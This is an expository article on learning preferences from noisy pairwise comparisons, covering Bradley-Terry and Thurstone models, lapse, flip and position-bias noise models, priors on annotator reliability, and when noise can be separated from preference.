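# Learning preferences from noisy feedback when the noise model is unknown

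## Preferences, feedback and the two things to be estimated

Preference learning means estimating what people value from the choices they make. A system shows someone two options at a time, records which one the person picks, and fits a number to each option so that the numbers predict later picks. Psychologists and economists developed most of the methods. Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues (2023) explain in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that AI developers adopted them because designers struggle to write a formula for what a household robot or a self-driving car should achieve, and human feedback lets them avoid writing one.

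People make errors when they answer: they hurry, misread the question, guess, or favour the option on the left. A system could correct for these errors if it knew how often they happened, but usually nobody knows. The system then has to use the same answers to estimate both the preferences and the noise model, which gives the probability of each answer given the preferences. This is called joint inference.

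### A user who contradicts herself

*A tutorial on learning from preferences and choices with Gaussian Processes* (Benavoli and Azzimonti, 2026) uses the example of an invented user, Alice, who says which of two room temperatures she prefers. Suppose she prefers 19 °C to 15 °C on Monday, but 15 °C to 19 °C on Thursday. She may have pressed the wrong button. The two temperatures may suit her almost equally well, so that her answer could go either way. She may have a settled preference for each activity, and have been resting on Monday and exercising on Thursday, or she may have changed her mind.

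People reverse their own choices often enough to matter for preference learning. In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) analysed the answers of 404 people who chose which of two hypothetical patients should receive the only available kidney. Participants came back for three to five sessions, and six of the comparisons appeared twice in every session, with the patients and features reordered each time to prevent answers from memory. On average, people changed their answer to a repeated comparison about 6 to 20% of the time. Some seemed to simplify their decision rule over the sessions, weighing fewer features, while others wavered without any such pattern. Keswani and colleagues want AI systems to follow considered changes of judgement and ignore those caused by fatigue, but the choice alone doesn't show which kind of change occurred.

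Haste explains only part of the inconsistency in people's answers. In the first of the two small studies in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences* (2024), which also used repeated kidney comparisons, people gave their usual answer 96.1% of the time overall and 97.8% of the time when they took at least six seconds.

Most methods for learning preferences assume that a user's preferences don't change while she answers, so they count every reversal as noise. This assumption looks false for some of the kidney participants.

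Errors can also occur without making the answers contradict each other. Benavoli and Azzimonti simulated nineteen answers from a slightly noisy Alice, who wrongly chose 15 °C over 19 °C and 21 °C over 19 °C. A ranking of all the temperatures can still agree with all nineteen answers, so someone who assumed every answer was correct would learn the wrong ranking without noticing a problem.

### From utility to choice probabilities

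Let u(A) be how much Alice values option A. Economists call this her utility and AI researchers call it reward; nobody observes it directly. A perfectly consistent Alice picks A over B exactly when u(A) > u(B). Her answers then reveal only her ranking of the options, because any utilities in the same order predict the same answers. A single contradiction also breaks this noise-free model. If the data contain both "19 over 15" and "15 over 19", no utilities fit, so the data have probability zero and Bayes' rule requires dividing by zero.

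In a random utility model, Alice's choices can vary because each time she considers an option, she perceives its utility plus a random error. She picks whichever option looks better at that moment. In *A Law of Comparative Judgment* (1927), the psychologist Louis Thurstone noted that one observer judges the same pair differently on different occasions, and concluded that the observer's inner response to a fixed stimulus must fluctuate.

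Call the two errors ε(A) and ε(B). Alice picks A when u(A) + ε(A) > u(B) + ε(B), which is the same as saying that ε(B) − ε(A) < u(A) − u(B). Hence

P(A over B) = F(u(A) − u(B)),

where F(x) is the probability that the difference between the two errors falls below x. The curve F is the link function: it turns a utility difference into a choice probability. Its shape depends on the distribution of the errors, and two distributions dominate the literature.

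If the errors are independent and normal with equal spread, their difference is normal too. Let σ be the standard deviation of that difference and Φ the cumulative curve of the standard normal distribution. Then

P(A over B) = Φ((u(A) − u(B)) / σ).

This is the simplest version of Thurstone's model.

The other standard choice is the Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell with a long right tail, under which an error falls below x with probability exp(−exp(−βx)). Set a = exp(βu(A)) and b = exp(βu(B)). Alice's perceived value of B then falls below x with probability exp(−b·exp(−βx)), and the formula for A has a in place of b. The probability that A wins is the chance that B falls below x, averaged over all the values x that A might take. Substituting t = exp(−βx) makes the average easy to compute:

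P(A over B) = ∫₀^∞ a·exp(−(a + b)t) dt = a / (a + b) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(u(A) − u(B)))).

The result is the logistic curve, and the model built on it is the Bradley-Terry model. *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model* (Hamilton, Tawn and Firth, 2023) collects more than twenty ways to arrive at the model. Ernst Zermelo published it in 1928 in work on chess, and Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry rediscovered it in 1952. It is now a standard assumption in the training of language models. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) describes how annotators compare two replies to the same prompt and a reward model learns from their choices how to score replies.

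The multiplier β is the rationality parameter, and a higher β means more consistent answers. When two options differ in utility by 1, Alice chooses the better one 73% of the time if β = 1 and 95% of the time if β = 3. If β = 0, she chooses at random. The normal model uses σ instead, and a larger σ means less consistent answers.

Noise therefore carries information. The share of times Alice picks 19 °C over 15 °C gives some indication of how far apart their utilities are for her, which perfectly consistent choices could not reveal. But doubling every utility and halving β leaves every probability unchanged, so the data determine only the product of β and the utilities, as Bierlaire notes in *Derivation of the logit model*, and analysts commonly set β to 1.

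### Four degrees of ignorance about noise

"The noise is unknown" can mean several things, and they differ a good deal in difficulty.

In the mildest case, the learner knows the form of the curve and has to estimate only one parameter, a β or σ that all users share. Every user's answers then help estimate it.

More often the noise level differs from user to user, and each user i needs a separate βᵢ. The kidney data are some evidence of this. When Keswani and colleagues modelled how stable people's answers were, stability still varied significantly between users after they controlled for the difficulty of the comparison, the complexity of the user's decision rule and reaction time. With a thousand users, the learner must estimate a thousand noise parameters, and it may have only a handful of answers for each.

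The noise level can also differ by question, so that two comparisons with the same utility gap have different error rates, perhaps because one requires the user to weigh eight features and the other only two. Keswani and colleagues found many more reversals on hard comparisons, but this alone does not show question-specific noise. They measured difficulty by how close the two patients were in estimated utility, and both standard curves predict more reversals for near-ties even when the noise level is constant. *On The Stability of Moral Preferences* therefore treats the number of differing features and the closeness of the options as separate possible causes of reversals.

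Thurstone had already allowed for noise that varies with the option. One specimen of handwriting might look excellent one day and mediocre the next, while another hardly fluctuated, so Thurstone gave each its own spread. *Equally Often Noticed Differences* works through an example with three specimens. One utility gap was 1.5 times as large as the other, but the specimens on either side of it also fluctuated more, and observers picked the better specimen 71% of the time for both pairs. Someone who assumed equal noise would have concluded that the gaps were equal.

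Last, the form of the curve may be unknown. Thurstone defended the normal curve partly by definition, spacing the utility scale so that fluctuations on it are normal, and conceded that other distributions "might be tried". Hamilton and colleagues report that the normal and logistic models usually give very similar fits. The two curves differ at the extremes, however. If both are scaled to give a 73% chance of a correct answer at a utility gap of 1, then at a gap of 6 the chance of a wrong answer is about one in 400 under the logistic curve and about one in 9,000 under the normal curve. A single mistaken answer to an easy question is therefore much stronger evidence against the current estimate under the normal curve. Other departures are larger, as when a user guesses at random on some fraction of questions, however easy they are.

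### The joint posterior

Bayesian statistics handles all four cases with one formula. Let uᵢ stand for all of user i's utilities and θᵢ for that user's noise parameters. Let yᵢₖ be user i's answer to question k, and D the full set of answers from n users. The posterior, the probability distribution over everything unknown after taking the answers into account, is

p(u₁, θ₁, …, uₙ, θₙ | D) = (1/Z) · ∏ᵢ [ p(uᵢ) · p(θᵢ) · ∏ₖ P(yᵢₖ | uᵢ, θᵢ) ].

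The innermost product is the likelihood, with the link function evaluated at each answer. The terms p(uᵢ) and p(θᵢ) are priors, which describe what the learner finds plausible before any answers arrive. If all users share one noise level, a single θ with one prior replaces the separate θᵢ and their priors. If noise differs by question, θᵢ has an entry for each question, and if the form of the curve is unknown, θᵢ describes the curve itself. The formula as written treats users as unrelated. A hierarchical model instead draws their parameters from a shared population distribution, which it also estimates.

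Z, the constant that makes the probabilities add up to one, is hard to compute because it requires integrating the bracketed expression over every possible value of every utility and noise parameter. With twenty options and one noise parameter, the integral for a single user has 21 dimensions, and a grid with ten points along each dimension would have 10²¹ points. A normal prior multiplied by a string of S-shaped curves is no longer normal, and no analytical expression for the posterior is available for the logistic curve. For the normal curve, Benavoli and Azzimonti give an exact expression for the posterior when the prior is normal and the noise level is fixed. This posterior is a skewed relative of the normal distribution, but its constant is an integral with as many dimensions as there are answers, which they approximate numerically. If σ is unknown, that constant changes with σ, and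 the learner must integrate over σ as well.

Sampling avoids computing Z. Each posterior sample is a complete guess at the unknowns, with a utility for every option and a noise level for every user, and the algorithm produces guesses roughly in proportion to their posterior probability. Many samples together show what the answers have left open, which a single best estimate hides. In the noise-free version of their example, Benavoli and Azzimonti drew 60,000 samples of Alice's utilities after nineteen answers, none of which mentioned 18 °C. Some samples put 20 °C above 18 °C and others put it below, so the answers did not yet show which she preferred. After forty answers, still without a direct comparison of the two, nearly every sample favoured 20 °C. The share of samples in which one option beats another estimates the probability that Alice prefers it, and a system can use that figure to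 decide whether to act or ask another question. Samples also preserve the link between utilities and noise. When large utility gaps with heavy noise explain the answers about as well as small gaps with light noise, some samples will have the first combination and others the second.

### One contradictory answer at three noise levels

A small calculation shows what is at stake in the noise level. Let d = u(19 °C) − u(15 °C), and suppose that everything so far leaves the learner with a normal distribution for d, with mean 1 and standard deviation 1. Alice probably prefers 19 °C. She now picks 15 °C. Under the normal curve the new mean has an exact formula. With v = √(1 + σ²) and φ the standard normal density,

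new mean = 1 − (1/v) · φ(1/v) / Φ(−1/v).

Suppose the true σ is 1, and compare a learner that fixes σ at 0.25 with one that fixes it at 4.

| Assumed σ | Chance of this answer, before Alice gave it | Estimate of d afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 (too low) | 17% | −0.46 |
| 1 (correct) | 24% | 0.08 |
| 4 (too high) | 40% | 0.77 |

If the system assumes too little noise, one answer overturns the ranking, and the system would start to cool Alice's house to 15 °C. If it assumes too much, the estimate barely moves, and the system would need many more answers to detect a real preference for 15 °C. With the correct noise level, the two temperatures are nearly tied.

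A learner that does not know σ can give each of the three values a probability of one third and use the answer to update its beliefs about both σ and d. Its estimate of d then falls to 0.31. The probability that σ = 4 rises from one third to one half, because an unexpected answer is more likely when noise is heavy, and the probability that σ = 0.25 drops to about one fifth. The learner has changed its view of both Alice's preferences and her reliability. With only one answer, the priors largely determine how much each view changes.

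## Ways of modelling how feedback is corrupted

The calculation for Alice varied only σ, but no value of σ describes someone who answers one question in five without reading it and so makes mistakes on easy questions too. Researchers have written formulas for other kinds of error, mostly for crowdsourcing, in which many strangers compare the same items online for pay.

Crowdsourcing models usually assume that all workers have the same utilities and differ only in their noise, so comparing workers' answers helps identify the unreliable ones. The formulas below also apply when each user has her own utilities, but the learner then has less evidence about each person. In these formulas, d = u(A) − u(B) is the utility gap between options A and B, and L(x) = 1 / (1 + exp(−x)) is the logistic curve.

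### The rationality parameter

The simplest model gives each user her own β:

P(A over B) = L(βd).

The ordinary Bradley-Terry model assumes that a worker considers both options every time she answers. *Finding the Signal in the Spam* (Shejole, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) extends it by giving each worker a β between −1 and 1. A worker with β = 1 follows the ordinary model, a spammer with β = 0 answers at random, and an adversary with β = −1 favours the worse option as strongly as a worker with β = 1 favours the better one. *Rank Aggregation via Heterogeneous Thurstone Preference Models* (2019) similarly extends Thurstone's model by giving each user a different noise level and allowing for some adversaries.

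Negative values matter because a worker who is reliably wrong still provides information, which the learner can recover by reversing her answers. Chen, Bennett and colleagues (2013), in *Pairwise Ranking Aggregation in a Crowdsourced Setting*, criticised an earlier model that described each worker's noise by a variance. A larger variance moves the probability of a correct answer towards one half but never below it, so such a model cannot distinguish a spammer from someone who misread the instructions and answers backwards.

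However, a negative β doesn't show why the person disagrees. Bugakova, Fedorova and colleagues note in *Aggregation of pairwise comparisons with reduction of biases* (2019) that a document most users prefer may appeal less to a minority who are neither spammers nor malicious. If the model assumes that all users share one set of utilities, it can only treat minority tastes as noise.

The noise level can also depend on how the system asks. *POLAR* (Tucker, Li et al., 2022), a toolbox for adjusting robots to their users' preferences, divides the utility gap by a constant c, so c corresponds to 1/β. It uses the smallest c for comparisons, a larger one for users' suggestions and the largest for ratings on an ordered scale. For example, someone wearing a robotic exoskeleton might suggest a faster gait and then find it uncomfortable.

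The β model handles easy questions poorly. For a positive β, the chance of a wrong answer falls roughly as exp(−βd), so it soon becomes negligible as d grows. This fits errors people make because they can't quite tell two similar options apart, a cause that Benavoli and Azzimonti call the limit of discernibility. The model doesn't account well for people pressing the wrong button, which can happen however far apart the options are.

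### Lapses and flips

A lapse model separates attention from judgement. Aczel, Theis and Wattenhofer (2026), in *Efficient Bayesian Inference from Noisy Pairwise Comparisons*, give each worker a quality q between 0 and 1:

P(A over B) = q·L(d) + (1 − q)/2.

With probability q, the worker compares the options and answers as the Bradley-Terry model predicts. Otherwise she picks either option with equal probability. Her lapse rate is 1 − q, so even on the easiest question she picks the worse option with probability (1 − q)/2.

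The model makes a strong assumption that a worker who lapses answers by flipping a coin. A worker with q = 0 is therefore right half the time, so the model cannot describe anyone who is usually wrong. In one of the datasets that Aczel and colleagues analysed, some workers who had not passed a screening test agreed with the final ranking less than half the time. The model could assign them a low quality but could not reverse their answers. It also assumes that lapses occur independently, whereas a tired person probably has several in a row.

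Chen and colleagues took the other route in their Crowd-BT model, where some answers come out backwards:

P(A over B) = η·L(d) + (1 − η)·L(−d).

Here η is the probability that the worker reports the true preference, and 1 − η is her flip rate. A perfect worker has η = 1, a spammer has η = 0.5, and a malicious or badly misinformed worker has η = 0. The "true preference" is itself random, with probabilities given by the Bradley-Terry model. *Bayesian Decision Process for Cost-Efficient Dynamic Ranking via Crowdsourcing* (Chen, Jiao and Lin, 2016) explains that a fully reliable worker can consider two similar items carefully and still choose the one with the lower score.

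The two formulas are more alike than they look. Since L(−d) = 1 − L(d), the flip model becomes

P(A over B) = (2η − 1)·L(d) + (1 − η),

which is the lapse model with q = 2η − 1. A 20% lapse rate and a 10% flip rate give the same probability for every answer to every question, so no quantity of comparisons could tell them apart. The models differ only when η is below one half, which would require a negative q. A researcher who expects some workers to answer backwards therefore needs the flip version, and otherwise the choice makes no difference to the likelihood.

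### The same user under two kinds of noise

The β model and the flip model describe the ideal worker, the spammer and the complete adversary in the same way, but they differ for every worker in between.

Take a user with a 20% lapse rate and two options with a utility gap of 2. She picks the better one with probability

0.8 × L(2) + 0.1 = 0.8 × 0.881 + 0.1 ≈ 0.80.

A user who never lapses but has a lower β can have exactly the same success rate. Solving L(2β) = 0.805 gives β = ½·ln(0.805/0.195), or about 0.71. If the learner asked only questions with this gap, it could never find out which user it was dealing with. At other gaps their success rates differ:

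| Utility gap | β = 1, no lapses | 20% lapse rate | β = 0.71, no lapses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 68% | 67% |
| 2 | 88% | 80% | 80% |
| 4 | 98% | 89% | 94% |
| 6 | 99.8% | 90% | 99% |

Hard questions do little to show which kind of noise is present. In 100 comparisons with a gap of 1, the user who lapses would make about 32 mistakes and the other user about 33. With a gap of 6, the user who lapses would make about ten mistakes and the other one or two. Easy questions therefore show which kind of noise is present, even though they give the learner little information about how the options rank.

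This only works if the learner knows which questions are easy. Crowdsourcing researchers often use "gold" pairs, whose correct answers they already know. Chen and colleagues suggest getting them from experts, or treating a pair as gold if more than ten workers have compared it and at least 90% agree. Shejole and colleagues describe a dataset in which workers judged which of two people looked older. Its creators removed spammers by testing workers on pairs with a large age difference. No expert can supply the answers for Alice's tastes, but a system could ask her an easy question, such as whether she prefers 19 °C or 35 °C.

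A person can have imprecise judgement and also lapse. Replacing L(d) with L(βd) in the lapse formula models both, but requires estimating β as well as the lapse rate.

### Errors that depend on the correct answer

Lapses and flips treat the two possible answers alike, but some people err more in one direction. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error-Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, studied medical records and estimated each observer's error rates without knowing the patients' true answers. In their model, which predates crowdsourcing, each question has a correct category, and observer j has a table of probabilities called a confusion matrix:

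P(j reports category m | the correct category is k) = θⱼ(k, m).

Each row of the table adds up to one. If category k occurs with frequency π(k), Bayes' rule combines the observers' reports:

P(correct category is k | reports) ∝ π(k) · ∏ⱼ θⱼ(k, report of j).

*The Benefits of a Model of Annotation* (Passonneau and Carpenter, 2014) gives an example with two categories, where category 2 is four times as common as category 1. Two annotators report category 1 and a third reports category 2. When category 1 is correct, the three annotators report it with probabilities 0.75, 0.65 and 0.9. When category 2 is correct, they report category 1 with probabilities 0.4, 0.3 and 0.2. Given these reports, category 1 has a weight of 0.2 × 0.75 × 0.65 × 0.1 = 0.00975 and category 2 has a weight of 0.8 × 0.4 × 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.0768. The probability of category 1 is therefore only 11%, even though a majority of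 the annotators reported it.

The matrix can also represent a spammer who favours one category. If an annotator reports category 1 nine times in ten, whatever the truth, her matrix has two identical rows and her reports cancel out of the calculation. An annotator who is always wrong is as useful as one who is always right, unless there are too many such adversaries. Passonneau and Carpenter warn that the model then cannot separate "the truth from the lies".

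For preferences, the categories could be "the left option is better" and "the right option is better". The trouble is that the matrix contains no utilities. Alice would have the same error rate when choosing between 19 °C and 18 °C as between 19 °C and 5 °C. Chen, Jiao and Lin object to noise of this kind in ranking, because workers usually order very different items more accurately than similar ones. One solution is to let the Bradley-Terry model supply the probability that each answer is correct. With d now standing for the left option's utility minus the right's,

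P(reports left) = θ(left, left)·L(d) + θ(right, left)·L(−d).

If the two error rates are equal, this is Crowd-BT. Unequal error rates describe someone who leans towards one side of the screen.

### Position and display

Survey researchers have known since at least the 1960s that the position of an option affects how often people choose it. Suppose the system places the options at random and a worker always clicks on the left one. She will pick the better option about half the time, so Crowd-BT would estimate η at about 0.5 and give her answers almost no weight. Bugakova and colleagues point out that this wastes information if a worker defaults to the left only when she is tired or confused.

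Their FactorBT model replaces the coin toss by a response to the display:

P(A over B) = L(γ)·L(d) + (1 − L(γ))·L(r·x).

The worker compares the options with probability L(γ). Otherwise she chooses A with probability L(r·x), where x holds the features of the display and the weights r measure how strongly she reacts to each. In the experiments of Bugakova and colleagues, a feature such as "on the left" or "has a certain background" equals 1 if only A has it, −1 if only B has it, and 0 if both or neither do. If every weight is zero, L(r·x) is one half and the model reduces to the lapse model.

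The model can correct only for features that someone recorded and that the researcher decided in advance were irrelevant. For example, colourful pictures on a page of search results may distract a worker who should be judging relevance. But if the goal is to learn which page she likes, the pictures may be part of why she likes it, and correcting for them would remove a real preference.

FactorBT also assumes that a biased answer ignores the options. Other models add the bias to d, as in L(d + b), so that it acts like extra utility. Shejole and colleagues describe one called BARP, in which b depends on the two items' groups. With b = 1 in favour of the left, a worker facing a tie would choose the left option 73% of the time, but if the right option were better by 6, she would choose the left less than 1% of the time. Under FactorBT, a worker who answers one question in five from the display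 alone, with a weight of 3 on the left, would make that mistake 19% of the time, so easy questions distinguish these two kinds of bias as well.

### Noise that varies with the option

Thurstone's handwriting specimens differed in how much people's impressions of them fluctuated. If the perceived value of each option has its own standard deviation s, and the fluctuations are independent and normal, then

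P(A over B) = Φ( d / √(s(A)² + s(B)²) ).

Statisticians call such noise heteroscedastic. The formula suits someone whose views are firm on familiar options and unsettled on the rest. Chen and colleagues mention the general form but set every s to 1 for simplicity, as many researchers do.

Unequal spreads can produce a pattern of choices that no single link function allows. Suppose option A has utility 2 and spread 3, B has utility 1 and spread 0.5, and C has utility 0 and spread 0.5. The user prefers A to B 63% of the time, A to C 74% of the time, and B to C 92% of the time. If the probability of each choice were an increasing function of the utility gap alone, A would beat C at least as often as B does, because A has the higher utility.

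The extra flexibility adds one parameter per option, which the learner must estimate from the comparisons that include that option. The formula is also wrong if options share fluctuations. For example, a hungry user may find every dish more attractive than usual, which doesn't change her comparisons between dishes. Benavoli and Azzimonti note that multinomial probit models, which extend Thurstone's model, allow for such correlated noise.

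### What a surprising answer does to the estimate

Suppose the learner currently estimates that A is better than B by d, and the user picks B. The slope of the log-likelihood measures how hard this one answer pushes the estimate of d downwards. For the β model the push is β·L(βd), which levels off at β as the gap grows. For the lapse model it is w·L(d), where

w = q·L(−d) / (q·L(−d) + (1 − q)/2).

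By Bayes' rule, w is the probability that the user was paying attention, given her answer. Aczel and colleagues weight each answer by w in their algorithm. The table compares three models that all predict that 80% of answers will be correct at a gap of 2.

| Noise model | Push at a gap of 2 | Push at a gap of 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Normal curve, σ = 2.33 | 0.61 | 1.24 |
| Logistic curve, β = 0.71 | 0.57 | 0.70 |
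| Logistic curve, 20% lapse rate | 0.43 | 0.02 |

Under the normal curve, a more surprising answer has a larger effect on the estimate. Under the lapse model, a very surprising answer has almost no effect, because the chance that the user was paying attention when she gave it is only 2%. If she had picked A, as expected, that chance would have been 89%. A 10% flip rate gives the same likelihood as the lapse model, so the answer has the same effect, 0.02.

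Lapse models are resistant to careless clicks but slow to correct wrong estimates. If the learner has overestimated the gap in value between two options, perhaps because of an earlier error, it will treat the first few answers that contradict its estimate as lapses. If it is also estimating the lapse rate, that estimate may rise at first, as if the user were careless.

In the other models, the effect of an answer depends on who gave it and what she saw. With a confusion matrix and no utilities, an answer from someone who errs 10% of the time in each direction always changes the odds by a factor of nine, however easy the question was. In FactorBT, the effect depends on which side of the screen the chosen option was on. The worker from the earlier example bases one answer in five on the display and favours the left. If she picks an option that is worse by 6 and was on the left, the chance that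 she compared the two is 1%. If the option was on the right, the chance is 17%, because her bias would rarely have led her to choose that side. With option-dependent noise, the push from a surprising answer at large gaps is roughly d / (s(A)² + s(B)²), so it is stronger when impressions of both options usually vary little.

### Priors on the noise

The prior on a user's noise matters most when she has given few answers. The usual prior for lapse and flip rates is a Beta distribution, which covers the range from 0 to 1.

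Aczel and colleagues give q a Beta(10, 2) prior, whose mean of 0.83 corresponds to a lapse rate of 17%. In their formula for updating q, the prior acts like ten extra answers, nine of them attentive, so it counts as much as the data for a worker who has made ten comparisons. A stronger prior can make the results worse. With Beta(200, 2), which assumes that nearly everyone is attentive, their method picked the best of 28 image-compression models in 80% of resampled datasets, down from 99%.

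In one simulation, Chen and colleagues used Beta(10, 1) as the prior for η, to express the assumption that all workers are very good. Its mean flip rate of 9% is equivalent to a lapse rate of 18%, close to the average under Beta(10, 2). Under this prior, a worker has only about a one in a thousand chance of being wrong more often than right, but one in four of the workers they simulated were. Such a prior builds in the assumption that most people answer in the right direction, so the learner needs many answers from someone who doesn't before its estimate for that person changes much. For confusion matrices, Passonneau and Carpenter give each row its own Dirichlet prior, which extends the Beta to more than two categories.

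The choice of prior for β depends on whether adversaries are possible. Shejole and colleagues use a normal prior, which allows the negative values that represent adversaries. If β must be positive, log-normal and Gamma priors are common, but they differ in how probable they make extreme users. A log-normal prior with median 1 and a standard deviation of 1 on the log scale gives about a 1% chance that β is below 0.1, where answers are close to random, and the same chance that it is above 10. An exponential prior with mean 1, the simplest Gamma, gives a 10% chance that β is below 0.1 and almost no chance that it is above 10. The exponential prior therefore suits a crowd with many spammers better than a group of experts.

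Any prior on β also depends on the scale of the utilities, because only the product of β and the utilities affects the answers. A β of 1 describes a rather unreliable user if typical utility gaps between options are around 1, but someone who almost never errs if the gaps are around 10. Shejole and colleagues therefore rescale the utilities to a standard size at each round of estimation and adjust every worker's β to compensate.

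## When the data can separate noise from preference

A quantity is identifiable if unlimited data of the given kind would determine it uniquely. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2022) calls a model unidentifiable if two settings of its parameters produce the same behaviour. The β model is unidentifiable because the answers depend only on the product of β and the utilities. A user with β = 1 and a utility gap of 2 picks the better option with probability L(2) = 0.88, and so does a user with β = 2 and a gap of 1.

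A Bayesian learner still produces an estimate of β, but much of it comes from the prior. Suppose log β and log d have independent standard normal priors, and the learner repeats one question until the answers establish that βd is exactly 2. The 95% range for β was 0.14 to 7.1 before the first answer, and is now 0.35 to 5.7, with a median of 1.41. Further answers will not narrow this range, and a sampler has to cover all of it.

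### Random noise and random tastes

A person's noise level affects all of her choices at once, so in data from many users, differences in noise might leave a pattern that differences in taste do not. Economists who study choices such as travel routes tried to find one. They describe each option by features, such as time and cost, and give each person i a set of weights wᵢ on those features. Her βᵢ multiplies every weight, so her choices depend only on the products θᵢ = βᵢwᵢ. A mixed logit model estimates how θ varies across the population. A later variant, the generalised multinomial logit (G-MNL), gives β its own distribution. When G-MNL fitted the data better than mixed logit, researchers often concluded that they had separated differences in noise from differences in taste.

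In *Can scale and coefficient heterogeneity be separated in random coefficients models?*, Hess and Rose argued that this conclusion was a mistake. Any distributions a researcher chooses for β and w imply some distribution for θ. A second researcher could assume that distribution directly, without mentioning β, and get the same likelihood for every possible dataset, so the two models are the same model written with different parameters. If the version with a random β fits better, this is because multiplying two random quantities gives θ a more flexible distribution, which any mixed logit could have used.

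The argument is easiest to follow with log-normal distributions, because the product of two log-normal quantities is also log-normal. Suppose people's weights on time and comfort vary, and in the data the logarithms of the two θs each have variance 1 and their covariance is 0.5. If β doesn't vary, people who care more about time also tend to care more about comfort, with a correlation of 0.5. If log β has variance 0.5, the two tastes are unrelated. If it has variance 0.75, the tastes are perfectly opposed, so those who care most about time care least about comfort. All three populations would make the same choices. The data rule out only variances of log β above 0.75, and even that limit assumes that β is independent of tastes.

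Hess and Train (2017), in *Correlation and Scale in Mixed Logit Models*, refined the argument by treating differences in noise as one of many sources of correlation among the θs. If some people have a higher β than others, all their θs are larger in magnitude, so the θs are correlated. Tastes themselves can also be correlated. Some buyers of household appliances respond strongly to both rebates and cheap loans, so those two weights rise together. Others dislike borrowing and want rebates, which pushes the correlation the other way. If a researcher estimates a correlation of 0.3, it is the net effect of both patterns and any variation in β, and the researcher cannot separate these effects using the choices alone.

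With ten features, a full mixed logit has 45 correlations to estimate. The usual G-MNL has a single parameter for all 45, and its users interpret that parameter as variation in noise. Hess and Train point out that it absorbs correlation from any source, so a significant estimate does not show that noise varies. At most, a researcher can test whether the 45 correlations follow the pattern that variation in β alone would produce. If the test doesn't reject that pattern, other causes could still have produced it, or there may be too little data to detect a departure from it.

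Hess and Train also define noise in a way that makes it harder, in principle, to separate from preference. They attribute a low β to factors that affect someone's choices but are missing from the model. A hiker who chooses trails for the birdsong looks erratic to a researcher who recorded only distance and gradient, but part of her apparent noise is an unmeasured preference.

### What the answers still reveal

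A system can learn much of what it needs without knowing β. If a user's β is positive, she picks her preferred option more than half the time, so the system can infer her ranking from her answers. It can also infer the ratios between her utility gaps. If the log-odds that Alice picks 19 °C are 3 against 15 °C and 1 against 17 °C, the utility gap between 19 °C and 15 °C is three times the gap between 19 °C and 17 °C, whatever her β. Similarly, economists divide the weight on travel time by the weight on cost to estimate how much a traveller would pay to save an hour, and β cancels in the division.

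These ratios are available only because people make errors. Knox and colleagues prove that, under the usual assumption that people compare total rewards, even unlimited error-free comparisons can fail to identify a reward function that leads to the right behaviour. For example, a ranking of "win", "nothing" and "lose" doesn't show whether an even chance of winning or losing is better than "nothing", because that depends on how the gap between "win" and "nothing" compares with the gap between "nothing" and "lose".

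If users share the same utilities, their relative noise levels are identifiable too. Suppose one user picks the better of two items 88% of the time and another picks it 73% of the time. Their log-odds are 2 and 1, so the first user's β is twice the second's. This inference fails if the users have different tastes, because the second may value the two items more equally.

Lapse rates are identifiable for a different reason. A 20% lapse rate limits accuracy to 90% even on the easiest questions, and rescaling the utilities can't change that limit. The learner can detect lapses without knowing which questions are easy, because utility gaps add up. If A beats B by 2 and B beats C by 2, then A beats C by 4. Under the logistic model without lapses, the log-odds must add up too. A user with β = 1 and a 20% lapse rate picks A over B about 80% of the time, and B over C equally often, which gives log-odds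 of 1.42 for each pair. A model without lapses would then predict log-odds of 2.83 for A over C, which means picking A 94% of the time, but she picks it only 89% of the time.

The shortfall would exceed two standard errors only after about 150 answers to each of the three questions. Detecting it also requires knowing the link function, because a learner that allows any curve could fit the same answers with one that levels off at 90%. Flips and lapses have the same formula when most answers are correct, so the same evidence determines the flip rate.

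### The sign problem

If β can be negative, a second ambiguity arises. Reversing the sign of every utility and every β leaves each product unchanged, since (−β)(−d) = βd. Rescaling the utilities to a standard size doesn't remove the ambiguity, because a set of utilities and its negative have the same size. Crowd-BT has the same symmetry. Shejole and colleagues describe it as a mixture of two Bradley-Terry models, one with the utilities and the other with their negatives. Replacing η by 1 − η for every worker and reversing the sign of every utility swaps the two components and leaves the mixture unchanged.

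So the data fit a ranking with mostly honest workers and the reverse ranking with mostly adversaries equally well, and only an assumption about people can rule out the second. Suppose each worker is either honest and always picks the better item, or an adversary and always picks the worse one, and the learner believes that nine in ten are honest. Two workers pick A and one picks B. If A is better, two workers are honest and one is an adversary, which has probability 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.081. If B is better, one is honest and two are adversaries, which has probability 0.9 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.009. If the learner had no view beforehand, A is therefore nine times as likely as B to be the better item. A learner who believes that half of all workers are adversaries gets 0.125 in both cases, and would learn nothing about which item is better even if a thousand workers all picked A.

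The assumption can be hard to spot in an algorithm. Shejole and colleagues use a prior on β that is centred on zero, so it favours neither honest workers nor adversaries. But their algorithm starts with every β at 0.8, so its first ranking treats all workers as fairly honest. Later steps improve on that ranking, so the starting value in effect determines the sign. A few questions with known answers would provide actual evidence about the sign.

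When a user has her own tastes, the majority's answers can't show whether she is choosing what she likes or what she dislikes. Someone who always chooses what she dislikes would give the same answers as someone with the opposite tastes who always chooses what she likes. Learning Alice's ranking from her comparisons alone therefore requires assuming that her β is positive, meaning that she tends to choose what she prefers.

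### When the unknown scale matters

A system that only has to find Alice's favourite temperature can set β to 1 and ignore the problem. The same applies to a robot that learns one reward function from one kind of feedback, since doubling every reward doesn't change which behaviour is best. Knox and colleagues mostly leave β out for this reason, but they note an exception when the learner also fits the rewards to objectives other than the answers. A penalty on large rewards, for example, would favour a gap of 1 with β = 2 over a gap of 2 with β = 1, though both fit the answers equally well.

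The scale also matters when a system adds utilities across people. Suppose Alice shares her house with Ben. She picks 19 °C over 17 °C 88% of the time, and he picks 17 °C over 19 °C 73% of the time. If both have β = 1, Alice gains 2 from the warmer setting and Ben loses 1, so a system that maximises total utility chooses 19 °C. If Alice's β is instead 4, because she answers very carefully, she gains only 0.5 and the system should choose 17 °C. Setting everyone's β to 1 gives more weight to people who answer consistently, whether or not they care more.

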